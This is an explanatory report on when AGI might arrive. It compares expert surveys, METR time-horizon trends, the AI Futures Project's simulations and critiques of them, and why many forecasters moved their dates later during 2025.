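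Researchers also give much earlier dates when the definition is looser. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The median respondent's date falls between 2029 and 2031. The sample was small. The survey also took place five months after LEAP's, so newer models may explain part of the difference.

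Differences in definition don't fully explain the later dates. Metaculus's harder question requires a robot to assemble a model car, which LEAP's definition does not, yet its median forecast is still about two decades earlier than the LEAP panel's.

### Have the experts overlooked recent models?

Researchers can publish AI papers without following the whole field or thinking about where it is heading. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace describes the survey's forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

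LEAP's panelists think about AI's future every month, and they too have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

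Yet correcting such errors might not change the AGI dates much. In wave 8, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Their median years for AGI were only three years apart, 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Both groups thus expect roughly two decades between AI that can complete those tasks and AI that meets the panel's definition of AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also suggests this, since people with short and long timelines predicted that year's results about equally well. They may disagree more about what benchmark improvements mean than about how benchmarks will improve.

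### Who gets counted?

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to study the question and publish a forecast than people who expect it in 2060. Well-known individual forecasts could therefore overrepresent early dates. AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting everyone it can reach, and its respondents disagree widely.

The surveys have selection problems too. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented. These staff see unreleased systems and may be better informed, but they may also have joined because they already expected AGI soon. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely than others to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier. Their lower response rate will have made the survey's date slightly later.

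LEAP's later dates are unlikely to be due mainly to its experts' professions. Many of them are economists and policy researchers, but the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting records, gave nearly the same dates.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

Two people who agree on how capable AI is today and how much research AGI still requires can forecast very different dates if they disagree about how fast that research will go. Suppose both think at the end of 2026 that AGI is twenty years of research away at the current pace. One expects the pace to stay the same, so she forecasts AGI at the end of 2046. The other expects AI to make research five times faster from the end of 2028. The remaining eighteen years of work would then take 3.6 years, so he forecasts AGI in mid-2032.

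There is some evidence that experts and forecasters differ on this point. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialize in AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

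Researchers are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that explosive growth would follow. AI Impacts, which finds its survey respondents through published papers, probably hears more from the academics.

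In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In that argument, AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. But the median respondent gave only a 20% chance that worldwide technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Both answers concern what happens after human-level AI arrives. When it arrives depends more on how much AI speeds up research before then, while it can do much of a researcher's job but not all of it.

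## How does a quantitative model turn trends into a date?

The AI Futures Project uses a simulation to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. The simulation starts from METR's time horizons and includes an estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces the December 2025 version, the group says that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. From a single measurement in May 2026, plausible inputs give dates from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

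### Fitting a trend to test results

METR has about 230 tasks, and each AI attempts each one several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the time a task takes a skilled human. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of 3-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours.

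The next step is to plot the leading models' horizons against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

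The estimated growth rate depends on the year in which the trend starts. On the revised set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubles every 196 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster has to decide whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

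### A worked example

If the doubling time stays constant, a short formula gives the wait:

time left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow about 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach that length in June 2029. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would do so in August 2030. If an Automated Coder needs three work-years instead, the horizon must double 10.9 times.

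METR's three doubling times give an even wider range. For the one-year requirement, they imply August 2028, September 2029 and May 2031. METR calculated the doubling times for 50% horizons, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the trend for 80% horizons is very similar.

The doublings might also get faster. The AI Futures Project gives two reasons to expect this, apart from AI speeding up research. First, going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills of a programmer than going from one-day to two-day projects. Second, an AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate can never reach.

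If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for n doublings is:

time left = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

| Required 80% horizon | First doubling takes | Date with steady doublings | Date if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 4 months | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 1 work-year | 5.5 months | August 2030 | March 2029 |
| 3 work-years | 4 months | Around the turn of 2030 | August 2028 |
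| 3 work-years | 5.5 months | May 2031 | July 2029 |

With four-month doublings, tripling the required horizon adds more than six months if the pace is steady but only about two if it accelerates. As the number of doublings, n, grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the wait approaches ten times the first doubling time. An AI that starts with four-month doublings would therefore reach any horizon, even a million years, within 40 months, or by September 2029.

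### Converting horizons into effective compute

In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges the accusation that it relies too heavily on extending straight lines on graphs. Extending a straight line into future dates assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing at the same rate. But shortages of chips, electricity or investment could slow that growth, and AI's help with research could speed it up.

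The simulation tracks the horizon against effective compute (training computation times algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time. It estimates how much effective compute has accompanied each doubling so far, and from this how much an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates how long the leading company will take to reach that amount.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that training computation grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year. If horizons double every four months, each tenfold increase in effective compute brings three doublings. The 9.3 doublings in the example therefore require about 1,300 times today's effective compute, which would take 3.1 years at these rates. If growth in training computation immediately fell to 1.25-fold a year, it would take 4.5 years. If AI instead doubled the pace of algorithmic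 progress, so that efficiency grew sixteenfold a year, it would take 1.9 years.

### Adding AI's help with research

How much AI helps depends on how much of the work it can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Thomas Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, with 8 inputs instead of 33. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so fast that only the human share takes time. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the work goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes the work ten times as fast.

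Research as a whole speeds up much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Kwa raises labor and computation each to an exponent below one, then multiplies the results. If the exponent for labor is 0.25, a tenfold increase in labor alone raises research output 1.8-fold, and a hundredfold increase raises it 3.2-fold.

Further improvements also get harder to find. In the simpler model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S is proportional to research output divided by S^β (not the same β as in METR's curve). Kwa puts this β between 0.3 and 1. If it is 0.5, then once algorithms are 100 times as efficient as today's, the same research output produces a tenth of today's growth rate.

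The AI Futures Project's version differs in some details, such as letting AI eventually automate all coding, while Kwa's always leaves some work for humans. In both, more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, which produces better algorithms and so more effective compute. The computer simulates this loop in small time steps.

Each run of the simulation gives one date. To get probabilities, the forecasters specify a range for each uncertain input, and the computer runs the simulation many times, drawing a new value from each range every time. A run with fast doublings and a low required horizon might reach an Automated Coder in 2027, while one with slow doublings and a high required horizon might take until the 2050s. If 15% of the runs reach an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, the simulated chance of one by then is 15%.

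The forecasters then adjust the result by judgment. In December 2025, the simulation's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, but Eli Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### From an Automated Coder to AGI

Once AI can do all the coding, the simulation tracks a second skill, research taste, which is the group's term for the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and learn from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all the coding and has the research taste of the best human researcher. To estimate when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI, will arrive, the group then has to translate ability at AI research into ability at everything else, a step it describes as very rough.

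Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas also become scarcer. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, the scarcity has the larger effect, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

Growing computing power and better coding also contribute to progress, so it can be quick even without that acceleration. Superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrived within one year of an Automated Coder in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. In August 2026 the group began to account for the time it takes to train a new model before better algorithms have an effect, which made the fastest outcomes less likely.

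### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The model behind *AI 2027* forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The AI Futures Project used two methods. The first extended the time-horizon trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each gave a 40% to 45% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The second method began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then added time for difficulties the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases, vague instructions and several interdependent projects. Lifland's median was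 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who used only the RE-Bench method, had a median of 2032.

A rough calculation suggests that AI's assumed help with research cut the model's forecast wait roughly in half. Lifland required a horizon of ten work-years, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take about 37 months in total. Making the AI cheap and fast enough adds about three months, after subtracting a small head start for unreleased models. Counting from spring 2025, that gives summer 2028 without AI's help. With that help and the same median inputs, the model gave January 2027.

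In December 2025, the new model with median inputs put the superhuman coder in December 2031. That is five years later than the old model with accelerating doublings, and a little over three years later than its September 2028 date with steady ones. The group divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
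| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power, which the old model ignored | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from fixing mistakes. The old model unintentionally assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency forever, even as improvements got harder to find. Its code also had a bug. If AI sped up progress 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, the halfway value should have been about 1.9, but the program used about 3.1. The bug alone had made the old median about nine months too early.

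A smaller part of the delay, about 0.6 years, came from new evidence that 80% horizons were growing more slowly than the group had expected. The newer model was better, but the size of the shift also shows that a forecast date can move a lot even when little in the world has changed.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026, the group had lost some confidence in time horizons as a basis for its dates. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and they gave the most weight to coding uplift. This is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds:

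time left = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The added part (the uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the required uplift were 32, as in the full simulation, the date would move only to about September 2028. The date therefore depends much less on the chosen target than it does with time horizons.

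Current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 in April 2026, but an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the dates would be:

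| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees overestimate uplift by the same proportion in every survey, the doubling time is still roughly right, but if growing enthusiasm makes them overestimate it more each time, the doubling time comes out too short.

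### Extrapolating revenue

In December 2025, the group had tried a very simple revenue forecast. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this forecast some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually leveled off.

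The August version relates revenue to AI capability rather than to time. So far, the leading developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches an Automated Coder, then use this relationship to calculate the corresponding ECI score. If they guessed 100 times today's revenue, the score would have to rise by 30 points, which would take two years at 15 points a year.

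Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on more than how capable a company's AI is, since it also rises when the company uses more of its computing power to serve customers or raises its prices. Partly for this reason, the forecasters expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, slower than Anthropic's recent tenfold pace.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But each forecaster chose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledges that its members may unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method. After adjustments, the three authors' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

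### Curves that reach infinity

The most detailed criticism of the *AI 2027* model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal mainly objects to the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. This curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

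titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched them closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. And the curve that the group had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation, because the forecasters supplied their own dates. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates.

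The AI Futures Project still defends the general shape of the curve, in which doublings accelerate. It argues that a time horizon naturally means a company should hire a human for tasks much longer than the horizon and use the AI for much shorter ones. If AI will one day be the better choice for tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually become infinite. Users who disagree can select steady growth in the model. Another blogger, who had put the chance of accelerating doublings near zero, praises the critique in *The practical value of flawed models* but still defends such models as useful.

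The group's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the curve will bend upward or how sharply. In METR's data up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fit much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity. The December 2025 model that followed *AI 2027*'s has the same problem. Kwa found that changing only the input that controls this acceleration could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August, the group itself was listing the disagreement over this input among the "huge weaknesses" of its time-horizon method.

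### Too few long tasks

No task in METR's tests takes a human more than 30 hours, so a horizon of one work-year is about 67 times the longest horizon METR can check directly. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of those and estimated the human times for the others. By May, METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

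With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, mainly because this removed a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model had scored high. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

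An error in the measured horizon changes the date less than an error in the doubling time does. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 6.2 hours instead of 3.1, the example needs one fewer doubling, and the date moves 4 to 5.5 months earlier. An error in the doubling time applies to all 9.3 doublings. When METR added and revised tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which moves the date more than ten months earlier.

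*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for many more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, and argues that METR has the money to add them. METR has said that it is working on longer tasks. These tasks would make estimates of the current horizon and the recent trend more reliable, but would still leave a large gap between five days and a year.

### No agreed horizon for an Automated Coder

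Lifland and Jurkovic used the same data in April 2025, but Lifland required a horizon of ten work-years for a superhuman coder and Jurkovic required 1.5 months. The difference is a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which takes 28 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They had to guess because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an engineer who knows the code. AI does worse on messier tasks, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced engineer does in a day. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, and raised it to ten years for METR's tasks to allow for the difference.

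Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. This is one reason they turned to coding uplift, where the plausible targets are much closer together.

### Limits on experiments

Another objection is that AI programmers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. The *AI 2027* model left this out, and the group's correction accounts for one of the five years by which its date moved. Kwa's simpler model is more conservative in some ways. It excludes accelerating doublings and full automation, gives labor only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labor and computation, and includes a slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2029. Even so, its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

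Changing labor's share within that range hardly moves the date, because computing power is also growing quickly and makes up for much of what labor can't do. The date moves back more if returns to research diminish faster or if AI's abilities turn into automated work more slowly. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will give superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. A stall can include a combination of slower growth in computing power and staff around 2030, no breakthroughs in AI design, and no new ways for companies to turn spending into better models. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses.

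## Why did many forecasters move their dates later in 2025?

Most forecasters who revised their AGI dates in 2025 moved them later. In late 2024, larger training runs had yielded less than AI companies hoped. In 2025, two prominent OpenAI models disappointed many users, and a trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Yet measured capability rose faster in 2025 than it had before 2024, because companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models than making them bigger.

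### Disappointing training runs

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to apply what it has learned to tasks such as answering questions or writing working code. Up to GPT-4, the most visible gains came from pretraining bigger models on more data.

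Late in 2024, reporters heard that improving models through pretraining was getting harder. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December article in the newsletter Understanding AI, collects their accounts. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was a much smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule. Also in December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

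SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, disagreed. It reported that Opus had trained well, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade its output. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. Few customers would have paid five times as much for the larger model if Anthropic could pass most of its ability on to Sonnet. Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right, since a company might withhold a model in either case.

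### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was much larger than GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and far more expensive to use. Yet it did worse at mathematics and programming than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 137 for GPT-4.5 and 142 for o1. The latest version of GPT-4o had scored 130, so GPT-4.5 was about 7 points better than the previous non-reasoning model, the same as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. These scores are uncertain by several points, and by more for older models, but they suggest that pretraining had produced another gain of the usual size. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because o1, a reasoning model, had already scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o.

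GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and its name led many people to expect a leap. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a Second Thoughts blog post drafted before the launch, was published afterward with one thought added and none changed. The post cites this as a sign of how uneventful GPT-5 was. The added thought was about a new feature that automatically selects whether to use long reasoning for a question, and by many reports it often selected wrongly.

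GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, only 3 points more than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. GPT-5 was 24 points ahead of the original GPT-4, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But most of that gain had already come with o1 and o3, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement to anyone who had been using them.

### The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

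In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, which mostly meant a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

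Programmers' mistaken belief that AI made them faster mattered as much for AGI forecasts as the slowdown itself. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development need to know how much it is helping now, and many had relied on programmers' own reports. If programmers who feel faster are in fact slower, those reports can't show that the speed-up has begun.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case. These programmers knew their code so well that AI could add little to their knowledge, and their projects had high standards, many unwritten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore have a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on METR's tidier tasks and still slow down an expert working on a familiar project. The trial also tested only the tools of early 2025. METR's later study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which suggests that the result didn't hold for long.

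### Doubts about reinforcement learning

If pretraining was yielding less, progress would depend more on reinforcement learning. Reasoning models usually learn this way by attempting many problems. A program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best when answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and nobody knew how well the gains would carry over to other work.

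Reinforcement learning had also been easy to expand only because it started small. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% as much computation for o3's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. A launch slide for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, implied 100%. If pretraining takes 1 unit of computation, going from 10% to 100% multiplies the computation for reinforcement learning by ten but raises the total only from 1.1 units to 2. Another tenfold increase would raise the total to 11. A company can make the first increase with the chips it has, but for the second it may have to build new data centers. The fast progress of late 2024 and early 2025 might therefore have been a one-time gain.

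Slower growth in computing power could also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. METR's time horizons and training computation have both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019. In the model, investment in computing power also produces algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computation. If computation grew at half its past exponential rate, a seven-month doubling time for horizons would become fourteen months. But the model excludes the possibility that AI could set off runaway progress through better software alone. Forecasters with early dates take that possibility seriously, so they have reason to reject the model's conclusion.

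### Who moved, and why

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the clearest account of a revision. His dates are for AI that can fully automate AI research and development, while the AI Futures Project's are for AGI, by which the group means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Revisions during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Start of 2025: 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 | August: about 15% and 45% |
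| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2025: median 2027 | February: 2028. August: end of 2029. November: around 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2025: median 2031 | July: 2033. November: 2035 |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce a jump, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but much less than he had thought possible. He also thought o3 might have caused a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the old rate.

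He thought full automation by the start of 2029 would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks AI could complete would have to double every 96 days to get there. He expected it to double every 170 days, and gave AI a 25% chance of reaching month-long tasks in time. Even after AI reached that level, he thought it would need about two more years to take over research engineering, and perhaps another 3 to 18 months to take over the rest of AI research.

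Some of the drop from 25% to 15% reflects the passing of time, and the rest came from the evidence. If the chance had been spread evenly over the four years, eight months without full automation would have lowered it to about 22%. But the probability he gave to full automation between the start of 2029 and the start of 2033 rose from 25% to 30%. He had mainly lost confidence in a sudden jump, and he saw a reasonable case that the steady progress of 2025 should have raised his probability for 2033.

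One commenter asked whether Greenblatt was inferring too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 was not built on a much better pretrained model. He took this as a sign that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since late 2022. When he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, he credited Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's argument that large gaps would remain after AI had mastered the benchmarks. He added that events like "the pretraining slowdown" had probably shaped his intuitions too, according to AI Futures Project. In August he broadly endorsed Greenblatt's analysis and moved his date to the end of 2029. His date was still earlier than Greenblatt's, partly because he saw about a 35% chance that time horizons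 would soon start doubling twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10% or 15%. By November, Kokotajlo's date was "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

In April, Lifland moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031, but he moved it later in July and again in November. He attributes the July revision to corrections to the *AI 2027* model and to "downlift", presumably METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down. The November revision followed early results from the group's new model, which gave later dates largely because of changed assumptions about how research speeds up. Much of his four-year shift therefore came from changes in modeling and had little to do with news about AI.

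These three forecasters influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate judgments would be. But Peter Wildeford, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions, also gave later dates over the year, as did Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community.

In FutureSearch's comparison of people with at least two published forecasts, only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his forecast earlier during 2025. The comparison treats loosely similar definitions of AGI as equivalent, so it is better evidence for the direction of the changes than for their size. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and software that lets models act as agents to all keep contributing to progress through 2028. His argument could therefore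 still hold if one of the four contributed less than he expected.

### Missing abilities

Some well-known sceptics of early dates thought AI lacked an ability that more of the usual training might not provide. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, argued that the main obstacle was the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee may be of little use for months and then become valuable by absorbing context, noticing mistakes and picking up small improvements, whereas a language model stays much the same whatever feedback it gets.

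Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a human, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

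Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that useful AI agents would take about a decade. He said agents couldn't remember what people told them and were poor at using computers. Coding tools had also helped him little on a recent project, because its code was unlike most of what the models had seen. He also criticized reinforcement learning. A model may take hundreds of steps to reach the right answer, and the training strengthens all of them, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would review the attempt and work out which steps had helped.

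In a November interview with Patel, Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. His main criticism was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who masters competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice, and who will probably have a worse career than one who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

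None of the three thought progress would stop. Their later dates depend on two claims, that AGI needs a new way of learning and that nobody could say when researchers would find one. One reply is that AI may not have to learn as people do. Companies can give models longer working memories, let them keep notes, and retrain them often, and a single model can learn from millions of users at once. Another reply is that AI good enough at research could find the missing method itself. The lack of continual learning would then delay AGI only if AI also needed continual learning to do that research.

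It was also unclear exactly what was missing. Second Thoughts suggested memory, continuous learning and possibly judgment and insight, but called all of these debatable and admitted to not knowing. Insight now looks like the weakest candidate, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). These results don't settle Patel's point, since employers, unlike mathematicians, usually can't give a model a self-contained problem.

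### Had progress slowed?

Epoch AI checked whether the pace of progress had changed by tracking the best ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit the scores of record-setting models better than a single line does. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by about 15 points a year afterward (13 to 18). The speed-up is fairly clear, but it could have begun anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't test whether a smooth acceleration would fit even better.

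The pace also varied after April 2024. The best score rose by 15 points in the about eight months between then and o1's release in December. It rose by another 12 points in the eleven months from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, or about 13 a year. People therefore had some reason to feel in 2025 that AI was improving more slowly than in late 2024, although it was still improving faster than in 2022 and 2023.

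The horizons in Epoch AI's data show the same unevenness. The doubling times below come from comparing two models at a time.

| From | To | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 5 to 39 minutes | 224 days |
| o1, December 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 39 to 91 minutes | 98 days |
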